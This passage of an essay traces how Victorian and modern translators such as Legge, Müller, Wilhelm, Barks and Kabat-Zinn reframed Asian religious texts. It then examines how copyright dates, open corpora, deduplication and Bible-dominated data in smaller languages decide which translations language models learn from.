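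Victorian scholars could also make the opposite mistake. In *Confucianism and Its Rivals* (1915), the sinologist Herbert Giles doubted that the Chinese had ever been "a religious people". His son Lionel translated the sayings of Confucius and sorted them under headings.

Evidence that Legge never saw supports part of his view, but it shows little sign of monotheism. In 1899, two years after his death, scholars recognised ancient writing on the bones that Shang kings had used for divination. In these inscriptions the kings ask whether Di will send rain or disaster, so Di was a great power and not just an emperor. But the kings sacrificed to their ancestors and to rivers and mountains, and seldom if ever to Di. The historian Robert Eno argued in 1990 that *di* may sometimes have meant the ancestors collectively.

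### Making books sacred

The volume that caused the quarrel belonged to the *Sacred Books of the East*, the fifty-volume series Müller launched in 1879. The *Taipei Times* (2003), reviewing Girardot, compares the series in scope and importance to the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The series title implies that a religion has sacred books, an idea that fits Confucianism awkwardly. Legge concedes in his preface that the old Chinese books do not claim to be inspired or to contain a revelation.

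James Legge selected and marked the Chinese classics to fit the *Sacred Books of the East* series. Most of the 305 pieces in the *Book of Poetry* describe customs, events and everyday life. Legge judged that these had "no claim to be included in the roll of Sacred Texts" and translated only the religious ones for the series. In the *Book of Documents*, he put an asterisk beside passages containing religious ideas. Neither decision was a mistranslation, but the first made an anthology with many love songs read like a book of worship, and the second directed readers of the *Documents* to its religious passages.

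Müller told the missionaries that he hoped to show them the "grains of gold" that lay under "a fearful amount of rubbish" in every book that anyone had called sacred. In his preface to the series, he wondered why such books contained so much that was "not only unmeaning, artificial, and silly, but even hideous and repellent". His test for telling the gold from the rubbish was roughly whether a Victorian Christian could join in the prayer.

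Historians of religion have made a broader criticism. Donald Lopez, who edited *Curators of the Buddha* (1995), argues that nineteenth-century scholars of Buddhism located the religion in old manuscripts, many of them in European libraries. Because they could read these manuscripts and most Asian Buddhists could not, the scholars felt entitled to tell Buddhists what Buddhism was. They saw what Buddhists did, such as making offerings to relics or paying monks to chant for the dead, as decay. Girardot sees this as a Protestant habit, since Protestants had judged the Catholic Church against the Bible in much the same way. The University of California Press says his book reaches the roots of later talk about China's "religious or nonreligious otherness". In *The Invention of World Religions* (2005), Tomoko Masuzawa argues that the familiar list of world religions, each with a founder and a scripture,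 kept Europe's idea of religion as the standard while appearing to treat all faiths as equals.

Legge's remarks on Daoism support them. He admired the *Daodejing* enough to promise a new translation, but said the living religion had developed "a system of grotesque beliefs and practices".

The complaint that the series neglected ritual is only partly right. Five of its volumes contain the *Śatapatha Brāhmaṇa*, an enormous Sanskrit manual of sacrifice. Two more cover Hindu household ceremonies, two contain the Chinese *Book of Rites*, and three cover the rules for Buddhist monks. Müller insisted on whole texts rather than attractive extracts. But the series presents ritual mainly as something from the distant past, and includes little of what people in his own day sang, recited or did. It has none of the vernacular hymns that most Hindus knew. Legge did include a popular Daoist tract on rewards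 and punishments, but such texts are unusual in the series.

The Pali Text Society, founded in 1881, applied the same method to one religion. Its founder, Thomas Rhys Davids, presented the Buddha as a reasonable moral teacher whose later followers had added the gods and ceremonies. Caroline Rhys Davids, his wife and eventual successor, translated the *Dhammasaṅgaṇī* in 1900 as *A Buddhist Manual of Psychological Ethics*. The Pali title means roughly "enumeration of phenomena", and monks in Thailand chant from the work at funerals. Her title fairly describes much of the book, which classifies states of mind as wholesome or unwholesome. It also associates the work with Western psychologists such as William James.

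### "Enlightenment"

*Bodhi*, the word for what the Buddha attained, comes from a root meaning to wake up or to understand. Writers in the early nineteenth century sometimes translated it as "intelligence". In *Beyond Enlightenment* (2006), the historian Richard Cohen traces the translation "enlightenment" from its first appearances in the 1830s to Müller, who wrote of "the Enlightened" in *The Times* in 1857 and reprinted the article in a popular collection of essays.

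The word "enlightenment" suited Müller's portrayal of the Buddha. It recalls the European Enlightenment, when philosophers used reason to challenge priests, and so makes the Buddha seem like a critic of superstition. It also has a Christian history, because theologians had long written of God enlightening the mind. Cohen argues that the word suggests a single event, the arrival of light, whereas *bodhi* is the understanding that a long path produces.

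Bodhi, whose paper on the shift to "awakening" was discussed earlier, thinks "enlightenment" has better support than its critics allow. Pali texts often use images of light for the Buddha's knowledge. In the first sermon, the Buddha says that vision, knowledge and then light (*āloko*) arose in him. "Enlightenment" may therefore be a reasonable translation with the wrong associations. "Awakening" also has associations from outside Buddhism, since English-speaking Christians have used the word for religious revivals since the eighteenth century.

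### How the I Ching acquired an unconscious

The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, began as a divination manual. A person with a question counts out yarrow stalks or throws coins to arrive at one of 64 hexagrams, figures made of six lines that are each solid (*yang*) or broken (*yin*). Each hexagram has a cryptic verdict and each line has its own short statement. Chinese scholars wrote commentaries on all of them for two thousand years.

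Legge published an English version of the I Ching in 1882, but the one most readers know was translated from German. Richard Wilhelm, a missionary in China, published the German version in 1924, and Cary Baynes, an American who had studied with Jung in Zurich, translated it into English in 1950. Baynes knew no Chinese and expected Wilhelm to check her work, but he died in 1930. *The Impact of Carl Jung's Psychological Views on Cary Baynes's Translation* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a note in which she says that her growing knowledge of Jung made up for this and gave her "a key to the archetypal world of the I Ching".

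Wilhelm had altered the book before Baynes saw it. He described his commentary as a summary of what China's leading philosophers had said, and named as his source a 1715 imperial edition that prints many of them together. Harrington (2026) compared Wilhelm's commentary with that edition in *Cheng Yi's Ambiguous Influence on the Wilhelm/Baynes I Ching*. The edition's main commentator is Cheng Yi, an eleventh-century philosopher whose work Wilhelm mistakenly credits to Cheng's brother.

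Hexagram 24 has one solid line under five broken ones, and its verdict includes the phrase "Friends come without blame." Cheng Yi takes the friends to be more solid lines, which will enter from below in later hexagrams and drive out the broken ones. He is thinking of the imperial court, where honest officials must gather allies before they can remove the selfish ones. Wilhelm reports this reading, then suggests that the friends could instead be the five broken lines, cordially welcoming the solid one. Harrington checked the eight commentaries on this verdict in the 1715 edition and found this second reading in none of them. A reader who trusts Wilhelm's description of his book will assume that it came from a Chinese philosopher.

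Harrington finds that Wilhelm consistently favors friendliness between yin and yang, self-reliance, and an inner strength that can resist fate. At hexagram 24, Wilhelm writes of turning to "one's inner light" and seeing "the Divine, the One" in the depths of the soul. Hexagram 47 recommends sacrifice. The Chinese commentator Cheng Yi reads this as a metaphor for the sincerity with which a ruler should seek good ministers, while Wilhelm tells the ruler to turn to God and pray.

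Wilhelm sometimes prints Cheng Yi's reading beside his own, so Harrington calls the work a collage. *A comparison of the Publication of the Chinese Classics* is more critical, and describes Wilhelm as mixing the oracle, its ancient commentaries and his own selection of interpretations "in a willful manner".

Baynes then chose English words that psychologists were already using. According to one ancient commentary, the hexagrams inspired inventions such as the plough, which came from hexagram 42. Wilhelm explained that such inventions copy an *Urbild*, an original image, which Baynes translated as "archetypal images". Zhang concludes that she turned Wilhelm's German into Jung's terminology, and approves of the result.

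The evidence of Jung's influence is weaker than it looks. "Archetype" was a normal English equivalent of *Urbild*, which translators of Kant had used before her. "The principle of individuation" is a literal translation of Wilhelm's German, and Zhang thinks Jung took the idea from Wilhelm and expanded it into his theory of how a person becomes whole. But readers in 1950 came to Jung's foreword first, so "archetype" and "the unconscious" in the text that followed were bound to remind them of Jung.

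In the foreword, Jung calls the oracle a "method of exploring the unconscious". He explains it by synchronicity, the idea that events happening together can share a meaning although neither causes the other. In his view, the coins can reveal the questioner's state of mind because they fall at the same moment. To demonstrate, he asked the book how it would fare with Western readers. He got hexagram 50, the Caldron, a vessel for ritual food, and took this to mean that the book had spiritual nourishment to offer and felt neglected.

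Jung knew no Chinese and had never been to China. He admitted that his argument had "of course never entered a Chinese mind", and he reported the traditional view that spirits move the stalks. A few pages later, though, he recast the spirits as unconscious forces that people "projected as gods". An educated Chinese reader might have rejected both explanations. Zeng (2023), in *The I Ching as a Potential Jungian Application*, recounts that Jung asked Hu Shih, a leading modern Chinese philosopher, for his opinion of the I Ching in the 1930s. According to Jung's memoir, Hu dismissed it as a collection of old magic spells. Some of Jung's followers now consult the I Ching for insight into their relationships with patients.

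### The Tibetan Book of the Dead

*Bardo Thödol* means "liberation through hearing in the intermediate state", the time between one life and the next. It belongs to a group of texts that Tibetans attribute to the eighth-century teacher Padmasambhava. A lama reads it aloud to a dead person so that they can escape rebirth by recognising the lights and deities that appear to them.

Walter Evans-Wentz gave the *Bardo Thödol* its English title, which he borrowed from the Egyptian *Book of the Dead*. He was an American member of the Theosophical Society, a movement that looked for one secret wisdom behind all religions. Evans-Wentz could not read Tibetan. The translation was largely the work of Kazi Dawa-Samdup, a headmaster in Sikkim who died in 1922, five years before the book appeared. Evans-Wentz added an introduction and extensive notes that contradicted the text. The *Bardo Thödol* warns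 that a person may be reborn as an animal, but Evans-Wentz told readers that this was a symbol for the uninitiated, because Theosophists held that a human soul could not return to animal form.

Jung wrote a commentary for the German edition of 1935, and later English editions include it. He treated the deities as contents of the mind and advised Westerners to read the book backwards. The last part, in which the dead person sees couples making love and is drawn towards a womb, reminded him of Freud. He thought a Westerner could start there and work back through the visions to the deepest layer of the psyche. A Tibetan lama reads the book forwards, because it follows the order of the dead person's experience and the best chance of liberation comes first.

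Donald Lopez's *The Tibetan Book of the Dead: A Biography* (2011) concludes that the famous book is not really Tibetan. This is a reasonable description of its notes, but the book also contains Dawa-Samdup's translation, and scholars have since published fuller translations from the Tibetan.

### From sati to a clinic

The Pali word *sati* is related to the Sanskrit for memory. One discourse defines the faculty of *sati* as belonging to someone who remembers what people did and said long ago. *Sati* is also part of the Buddha's eightfold path, where it means keeping something in mind, such as the breath, the body or the teaching.

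British translators tried several words for the Pali term *sati*, including "meditation" and "conscience". Rupert Gethin, a scholar of Pali, credits Thomas Rhys Davids with settling on "mindfulness" in 1881, in his volume for Müller's series. It was a good choice because it kept the term's link with memory. In Victorian English, to be mindful of a duty was to remember it.

Nyanaponika Thera, a German-born monk in Sri Lanka, gave mindfulness a new emphasis in *The Heart of Buddhist Meditation* (1954). He had learned a method from the Burmese monk Mahasi Sayadaw and described its first stage as "bare attention", noticing what happens without reacting. He saw this as the beginning of a practice that led to liberation from rebirth. In 1979 Jon Kabat-Zinn, a molecular biologist and student of meditation, opened a stress clinic at the University of Massachusetts. He later defined mindfulness as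 paying attention "on purpose, in the present moment, and nonjudgmentally". He has recalled working hard to keep his course from seeming Buddhist, because patients and doctors might have refused it.

That definition retains very little of the idea of memory, and it conflicts with an old Buddhist definition. In the *Questions of Milinda*, a Pali dialogue between a king and a monk, *sati* involves a kind of judgement, because it calls to mind which qualities are wholesome and which are not, so the practitioner can pursue the first and avoid the second. Eight-week courses also tend to omit an exercise from the discourse on establishing *sati* in which monks compare their own bodies with a rotting corpse.

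Kabat-Zinn was designing a treatment rather than translating a Buddhist discourse. Psychologists adapted his technique to prevent relapse in people with repeated depression, and Britain's health guidelines have recommended it for that since 2004. But "mindfulness" now names both the clinical technique and the Buddhist concept, so a translator who writes "right mindfulness" today can't count on readers to understand it as Rhys Davids's readers did.

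### Suzuki's Zen

Daisetz Teitaro Suzuki did more than anyone else to explain Zen in English. He was a Japanese layman who had trained at a Zen temple, and he lived in Illinois from 1897 to 1908, working for a publisher who wanted to reconcile religion with science. His many books present Zen as a direct experience that doctrines and institutions can only point towards.

In *The Zen Doctrine of No-Mind* (1949), Suzuki often translates *wunian* as "the Unconscious". *Wunian* is a central term in the *Platform Sutra*, a Chinese text presented as a record of the monk Huineng's teaching. It means "no-thought", which is how Philip Yampolsky renders it in his scholarly translation of 1967, and the sutra explains that a person may think without clinging to the thoughts. Suzuki warned that he did not mean what psychologists meant by "the Unconscious", but readers who knew Freud or Jung would find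 the warning hard to keep in mind. Jung himself had introduced one of Suzuki's earlier books to German readers.

Robert Sharf, a historian of Buddhism, questions the emphasis on experience. In a 1995 essay, he points out that the two modern Japanese words for "experience", *keiken* and *taiken*, became common only in the late nineteenth century, when scholars needed equivalents for European philosophical terms. Life in a Zen monastery consisted largely of ritual, study and strict etiquette. Sharf accepts that monks had powerful experiences but denies that their tradition treated these as its foundation. He suspects that Suzuki and his friend, the philosopher Nishida Kitarō, took that idea in part from the American philosopher William James. If he is right, Western readers could recognise Zen easily because some of what they were reading came from Western philosophy.

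### Rumi without Islam

Jalal al-Din Rumi taught Islamic law in Konya, in what is now Turkey, and drew on the Quran throughout his Persian verse. The American poet Coleman Barks, whose versions made Rumi a bestseller in the 1990s, does not read Persian. He reworks literal translations, mostly by British scholars, into free verse.

His best-known line is "Out beyond ideas of wrongdoing and rightdoing, there is a field." The Persian begins *az kufr o ze islām birūn sahrā'ī-st*, literally "beyond unbelief and Islam there is a desert plain". *Kufr* is the Quranic term for refusing God. Barks replaces a Muslim's two religious categories with two moral ones that aren't tied to any religion. In the next lines of the Persian, an *ʿārif*, a mystic who knows God, reaches the plain and lays down his head, which Barks changes to a soul lying down in the grass.

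"Beyond Islam" is startling from a Muslim preacher, and Sufi readers have generally taken it to mean that someone absorbed in God no longer notices such categories. Defenders of Barks can say that little is lost by leaving Islam out, since Rumi wanted to go beyond it here. But without it, "beyond wrongdoing and rightdoing" startles few modern Americans and can easily pass for advice about not judging people.

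A poem about the houris, the companions the Quran promises in paradise, loses more in Barks's version. Rumi tells the listener, if asked about them, to show his face and answer, "Like this." Barks turns the houris into "the perfect satisfaction of all our sexual wanting". When Rozina Ali wrote about such changes in *The New Yorker* in 2017, Barks told her that religion is a great source of contention in the world. So he removed the Islamic content deliberately, and for kind reasons. Legge's readers at least knew from his preface that they were getting a missionary's opinion.

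### Reformers and believers

Asians as well as Westerners shaped this outlook. Suzuki was Japanese, and so was his teacher Soyen Shaku, who presented Buddhism as compatible with science at the World's Parliament of Religions in Chicago in 1893. Anagarika Dharmapala of Sri Lanka also spoke there. David McMahan's *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2008) argues that Asians and Westerners together created the rational, meditative, unritualistic Buddhism that many people now think of as the original. This Buddhism drew on Protestant Christianity, science, and the Romantics' trust in inner experience.

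The reformers had their own motive for portraying the Buddha as someone who reasoned like a scientist. It was a good answer to the missionaries and colonial officials in Sri Lanka and Burma who called Buddhism idolatrous and backward. The reformers also helped make meditation common among laypeople. Sharf notes that Dharmapala learned meditation from an old manuscript because he had no teacher, and argues that few monks meditated seriously before the revival. Mahasi Sayadaw, whose method Nyanaponika learned, taught thousands of Burmese laypeople who were not meditating to please Westerners.

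European books influenced the reformers in turn. Gandhi first read the Gita in London, in Edwin Arnold's English verse. Niranjana worried about exactly this, that Indians would learn about their past from the coloniser's translation. McMahan's history suggests that her worry captures only part of what happened. Gandhi and Dharmapala used what they read for purposes that Arnold and Rhys Davids had not imagined, and their Hinduism and Buddhism are now real parts of those religions. Someone who calls mindfulness inauthentic has to explain why a twentieth-century Burmese reform is less authentic than an eighth-century Chinese one. A writer does get the dates wrong, however, by crediting the Buddha with a view that someone worked out much later in Rangoon or Illinois.

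Translators who are devoted to a text can also frame it through their own beliefs. A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada came from Calcutta to New York in 1965 and founded the Hare Krishna movement there. He belonged to a Bengali tradition that worships Krishna as the supreme God, and his *Bhagavad-gītā As It Is* (1968) follows that tradition's earlier commentators. Verse 5.6 says that renunciation is hard to attain without *yoga*. Purohit Swami translated *yoga* here as "spirituality", while Prabhupada translated it as "the devotional service of the Lord". Hindus who regard ultimate reality as impersonal, as the philosopher Shankara did, would find Prabhupada's translation much too narrow.

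In his long commentaries, Prabhupada argues against them by name, although his title implies that the book presents the Gita without interpretation. His complete edition also prints each verse in Sanskrit with a word-by-word gloss, so a reader curious about "devotional service" can find that the original word is *yoga*. Barks's readers can't trace his wording back to *kufr* in this way.

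## Which translations do language models learn from?

A developer who trains only on text that anyone may copy can use Legge's Analects but not Barks's Rumi. Copyright therefore affects which translators a model learns from. In the United States, whether a book is still under copyright depends mostly on when it was published.

### Free by date

US copyright has expired for works published before 1931, as Russell explains in *Welcome to 1930!* (2026), and the cutoff moves forward a year every January. Books published from 1931 through 1977 can stay in copyright for 95 years. Some American books lost protection early because nobody renewed their copyright, so the future dates in this table are the latest possible.

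| Translation | Published | US status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| George Sale, the Quran | 1734 | Free |
| James Legge, Analects | 1861 | Free |
| *Sacred Books of the East* | 1879–1910 | Free |
| Edwin Arnold, Gita | 1885 | Free |
| Evans-Wentz and Dawa-Samdup, *Tibetan Book of the Dead* | 1927 | Free |
| Marmaduke Pickthall, the Quran | 1930 | Free since January |
| Purohit Swami, Gita | 1935 | Free by 2031 |
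| Arthur Waley, Analects | 1938 | Free by 2034 |
| Wilhelm and Baynes, *I Ching* | 1950 | Free by 2046 |
| D. C. Lau, Analects | 1979 | In copyright |
| Coleman Barks, *The Essential Rumi* | 1995 | In copyright |
| Bodhi, *Connected Discourses of the Buddha* | 2000 | In copyright |
| Sujato, Pali discourses | 2018 | Free by the translator's choice |

The effect is easiest to see with the Quran. Until recently, most English translations that were free to use were by Christians. One was by Sale, a London lawyer, who wrote in his preface that Providence had reserved "the glory of" the Quran's "overthrow" for Protestants. Pickthall, an English convert to Islam, wanted a version that Muslims could accept, but his translation has only just become free to use.

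Copyright expires by date, regardless of the translator's outlook. Kisari Mohan Ganguli's complete Mahabharata, published in Calcutta between 1883 and 1896, is in the public domain, as are Legge's translations and Suzuki's first essays on Zen. Some of the strongest Western framings are still in copyright. A developer who wants a free English *I Ching* will probably use Legge's, which has no archetypes and no foreword by Jung. The main gap in the public domain is later scholarship that disputed the Victorians' readings, such as Lau's and Slingerland's translations of the Analects.

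Copyright can also cover only some volumes of a translation. Reynold Nicholson, one of the scholars whose literal versions Barks reworked, published his translation of Rumi's *Masnavi* in 1926, 1930 and 1934. The first two volumes are in the public domain in the United States, but the last may stay in copyright until 2030.

Many other countries count the copyright term from the author's death. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built *Common Corpus*, a dataset of about two trillion tokens, from openly licensed and out-of-copyright text. They accepted works by authors from outside the United States once the author had been dead for 70 years. Purohit Swami died in 1941, so his Gita translation qualifies under their rule years before its US copyright expires.

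### Routes into the training data

Translations reach language models most simply through Project Gutenberg, whose volunteers have put more than 75,000 books online as plain text, including Legge's Analects, Arnold's Gita and Sale's Quran. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that includes every English book Project Gutenberg's catalogue marks as public domain. The collection also includes Wikisource, the Wikimedia library where volunteers transcribe old books, and more than 130,000 scanned books published before 1929. Its compilers gathered the data in late 2024, too early to include Pickthall's Quran. They trained two models on the collection to show that such text is enough for a competitive system.

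The Internet Sacred Text Archive, which John Bruno Hare started in 1999, holds the *Sacred Books of the East* and hundreds of other old translations. The Common Pile's list of sources does not include it. For its general web text, the project kept only pages with a Creative Commons marker (a standard label by which an author permits reuse), and only from 537 domains that passed a manual check. Books whose copyright has expired need no such label, so this filter, which was meant to find text anyone may copy, could exclude a website full of Legge's translations. Developers who use ordinary web crawls don't apply this filter, and they have probably collected much of the archive.

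Research libraries provide far more books. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard, about 242 billion tokens. In the full collection, 89% of the volumes with a usable date come from 1820 to 1920, and more than half come from 1880 to 1910, almost exactly when Müller's series appeared. A classifier assigned about 12% of the collection to philosophy, psychology and religion. Most of those books are presumably about Christianity, and the catalogue figures don't separate out translations of Asian texts.

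These scans reach models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that got 97.68% of its training text from the Harvard books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a larger one, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026), on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because of US copyright. A model like talkie has had to learn about Confucius largely from the work of Legge's generation.

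A scan is a poor substitute for a clean transcription, though, because the software that turns page images into letters makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A model should therefore learn more from Legge's translations on Project Gutenberg than from those in a Harvard scan. Müller's series is likely to scan especially badly because it spells Asian names with accents and italic letters. The Jains, for example, are "Gainas", with an italic G for the J sound, and plain text loses the italic.

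Some living translators have made their work freely available. Sujato's public-domain translations are also on the software site GitHub as data files, as Metzger and Phophichit note, while Bodhi's come out as books from Wisdom Publications. Ṭhānissaro's are free to read at dhammatalks.org, but their licence forbids commercial use. The translations of the Tibetan canon by 84000 are also free to read, but their licence forbids both commercial use and adaptation. The Common Pile excludes everything with either restriction. Sujato's GitHub files would probably be left out too, because they are in JSON format, which isn't among the fifteen kinds of code file that the project kept for training.

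Developers sometimes give up useful text for legal reasons. Hutchinson recounts that Masakhane, an African language technology project, had been training translation systems on material from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. In 2023 its lawyers advised that this breached copyright. Masakhane asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

### English translations, European originals

Open corpora contain much less of the source texts than of English writing about them. The Common Pile is English by design. Common Corpus is multilingual, but nearly half of it, about 969 billion tokens, is English. It has 36 billion tokens of Latin, 2.7 billion of Arabic, 2.2 billion of Chinese and less than half a billion of Hindi. Sanskrit and Pali are not among its fifty largest languages. English makes up 44% of the Harvard text, and the other languages in its top ten are all European except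 Hebrew, at 1%.

These figures reflect what European and American libraries own and have scanned. They don't describe the training data of commercial models, whose developers crawl the Chinese web and can buy or commission text. A model trained on Common Corpus alone, however, would have very little Chinese commentary in its training data to offset a Victorian translator's interpretation.

C4 is a cleaned-up web crawl from April 2019. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited it in 2021 and found that its largest sources were Google's patent pages and Wikipedia. Many websites have since restricted crawling. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4. If this trend continues, public-domain text, including old translations, could make up more of what cautious developers can use.

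### Books that models were not supposed to have

Commercial developers have also used copyrighted books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had trained models on some of its library. Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping the pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In a separate case that month, the court record showed that Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Langlais and colleagues report that many models learned from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books, before a legal complaint forced it offline.

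Collections of that size very probably include translations by Bodhi, Slingerland and Barks. The date line should therefore matter much more for models like talkie and those trained on the Common Pile than for Claude or Llama. If a commercial chatbot uses Victorian phrasing, the reason is probably not that only Victorian books were available to it.

Copyright still affects these models indirectly, because it limits what people can put online. Many websites host the whole of Legge's Analects, which anyone may post, whereas posting the whole of Slingerland's would risk a copyright complaint from the publisher. Even a developer who ignores copyright will therefore find more copies of the older translation on the web. Removing duplicates reduces this imbalance, but it works better on whole books than on extracts.

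### Quotations may count for more than books

Language models may well learn more from writing that quotes a translation than from the translation itself, just as most people who have come across a line of the Gita have never opened the book.

The Common Pile allows a rough comparison of sources, because Kandpal and colleagues published the recipe for their training data. Project Gutenberg supplies 0.5% of the tokens, scanned pre-1929 books 1.2% and books from the Library of Congress 0.2%. The Wikimedia sites, which include Wikipedia and Wikiquote, supply 8.6%. The difference is partly deliberate, since the developers ran the Wikimedia text through training six times and the Gutenberg books once. If a saying appears in one Gutenberg book, one Wikipedia article and one Wikiquote page, the model is trained on it once from the book and twelve times from the other two pages.

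The way developers remove duplicates also favors quotations. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their runs of twenty tokens. This rule would normally catch a second complete copy of Legge, although scanning errors might make the two copies differ enough for both to stay. An essay that quotes three sentences of Legge shares too little with the book to count as a duplicate, so it stays, along with every other essay that quotes the same three sentences.

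Quotation also brings copyrighted modern translations into openly licensed training data. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, makes up 13.5% of the Common Pile's training mix. Most of that is about programming, but there are sites for Buddhism, Hinduism and Islam, where people support their answers with passages from whichever translation they own. The makers of the Common Pile acknowledge that openly licensed documents can contain snippets of copyrighted books. For example, Barks's line about a field beyond wrongdoing and rightdoing is quoted all over the web, although *The Essential Rumi* is still in copyright.

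Sometimes the wording that spreads doesn't come from a published translation. In a 1965 television interview, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recalled a line of the Gita as "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." The Sanskrit word is *kāla*, which most translators give as "time". Oppenheimer had studied Sanskrit with Arthur Ryder, whose 1929 translation has "death", but the sentence is Oppenheimer's own. Chandra and Ranjan quote it in their paper on Hindu philosophy, even though they analyse Easwaran's translation of the Gita, which has "time". A model trained on papers like theirs also learns from Oppenheimer's wording.

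There are two reasons for caution about this argument. Kandpal and colleagues give one figure for all the Wikimedia sites, including Wikisource, so some of that share consists of complete old translations. The two routes may also carry different translators' wording. An encyclopedia article on *ren* is more likely to say "humaneness" or "benevolence" than Legge's "perfect virtue", because its editors have read more recent books. The indirect route may therefore weaken a Victorian translator's influence on the key terms while strengthening it for famous sayings, which people tend to copy in the form they first found.

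### Counting a translator's phrases

Anyone can test much of this in an open corpus by counting phrases that only one translator uses. Nobody appears to have published such a count for translations of scripture, though it would take little work.

The difficulty used to be searching trillions of words. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that does it with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Take a corpus of five words, "monks sat and monks ate". The software lists the text that begins at each word and puts the results in alphabetical order:

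1. and monks ate
2. ate
3. monks ate
4. monks sat and monks ate
5. sat and monks ate

The entries that start with "monks" are now together on lines 3 and 4, so the word occurs twice. The same method works for a phrase of any length. The software finds the first and last matching lines by repeatedly halving the list, much as one looks up a name in a phone book. Narrowing 4.6 trillion entries down to one takes about 42 steps.

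OLMoTrace uses this index in the other direction, starting from what a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The software finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in 3.2 billion training documents. To select the most unusual, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so that long stretches and rare words lower the score, and keeps the stretches with the lowest scores. For an answer of 450 tokens it keeps 23 stretches, and it shows up to ten documents for each. The whole search takes about four and a half seconds. The stretches can be odd fragments. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one match from a short biography of Celine Dion is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

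For Analects 12.1, a researcher could compare how often Legge's "subdue one's self and return to propriety" and Slingerland's "Restraining yourself and returning to the rites" appear. One verse wouldn't be enough, because famous verses are often quoted. A fair count would cover perhaps fifty passages, some well known and some obscure, and would first check each phrase against the other translations. If Legge's wording was more common only for the famous passages, quotations would be the likely reason. If it was more common for both, complete copies of his book would be a better explanation. Chandra and Kulkarni's comparison of three Gita translations suggests that translators differ enough for this to work, and *An evaluation of Google Translate for Sanskrit to English translation* (2023) found that a machine-translated Gita and Easwaran's also had different common phrases. Spelling can also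 identify a source, as "Khândogya" points to Müller's series or to someone quoting it because almost everyone now writes "Chandogya".

Exact matching becomes unreliable when the text has been edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than fifteen tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results, because each new name splits a long match in two. A website that modernises Legge's "one's self" to "oneself" would split a match with his sentence in the same way, and so would a scanning error. Short phrases are more likely to survive such changes, but they are also more likely to occur by chance.

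A count also has to allow for how often developers repeat a text in training, since a phrase in text repeated six times matters more than the raw total suggests. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of what a model wrote. The totals also don't show why a page quotes a translator. An article that quotes "subdue one's self" to argue that Legge's translation is wrong still adds one to Legge's count.

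## What happens when much of a language's training text is Bible translation?

Legge's Analects is a tiny fraction of the English on the web. In many smaller languages, a single translated book, usually the Bible, makes up a large part of all the text online. Unlike Legge, who translated Chinese books into English, Bible translators brought a Christian book into Yoruba, Igbo and Maori, and they often borrowed words from the religions they hoped to replace.

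### Why researchers use the Bible

To train a translation system, researchers need parallel text, the same sentences in two languages. Matching an ordinary book to its translation takes work, because translators split and merge sentences. Bible translators keep the chapter and verse numbers, so a program can pair each verse in Yoruba with the same verse in English. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, notes that Bibles exist in more than 2,000 languages and that many have permissive licences, but that their subject matter is narrow and their language often old and formal. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), on a language of northeast India, calls parallel Bibles a resource "of last resort".

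The Jehovah's Witnesses' website has been another source. JW300, the dataset Masakhane asked permission to use, has about 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages, mostly from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*.

To find out which scriptures language researchers use, Hutchinson searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, in August 2023. The archive's search engine gives different totals for the same query, so Hutchinson ran each search ten times and recorded the lowest and highest.

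| Search term | Results |
|---|---|
| Bible | 1,920 to 3,890 |
| Quran | 291 to 547 |
| Torah | 25 to 153 |
| Vedas | 22 to 51 |
| Tripitaka (the Buddhist canon) | 7 |
| Upanishads | 6 |
| Zhuangzi | 3 |
| Tao-te Ching | 0 |

Not all of these papers use the text they mention. Hutchinson checked the first 100 results for "bible" and the first 100 for "koran", and discarded 48 of the 200 as irrelevant. The count of zero may be partly due to spelling, since the search could have missed papers that use "Daodejing". The archive also leaves out work published elsewhere, such as Chandra and Ranjan's analysis of the Upanishads. But none of this could explain a gap of several hundred to one. Of the 88 relevant papers on the Bible, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Researchers mostly described the Bible as large, convenient and available in many languages, and seldom mentioned that it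 is a religious text.

### How much of the data is Bible text

The audit of MADLAD-400 that Hutchinson cites was quick. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) explain that two of them divided up the 498 languages, partly by which scripts they could read, and looked at 20 documents in each. They did not speak most of the languages. Many of their notes are as short as "good; bible". For Filipino they wrote "more bible than expected for such a major language". Besides the 141 languages with significant amounts of Bible text, they found 37 with significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text. They set no threshold for "significant", so the figures show how widespread the material is but not how much of each language's text it makes up.

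In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) counted the documents in their web dataset that came from known Bible and Wikipedia sites. The dataset covers 1,868 combinations of a language and a script. In 1,320 of them (70%), those sites supplied more than half of the documents, mostly Bible text. However, about a third of the 1,868 combinations have 100 documents or fewer, too few to teach a model much.

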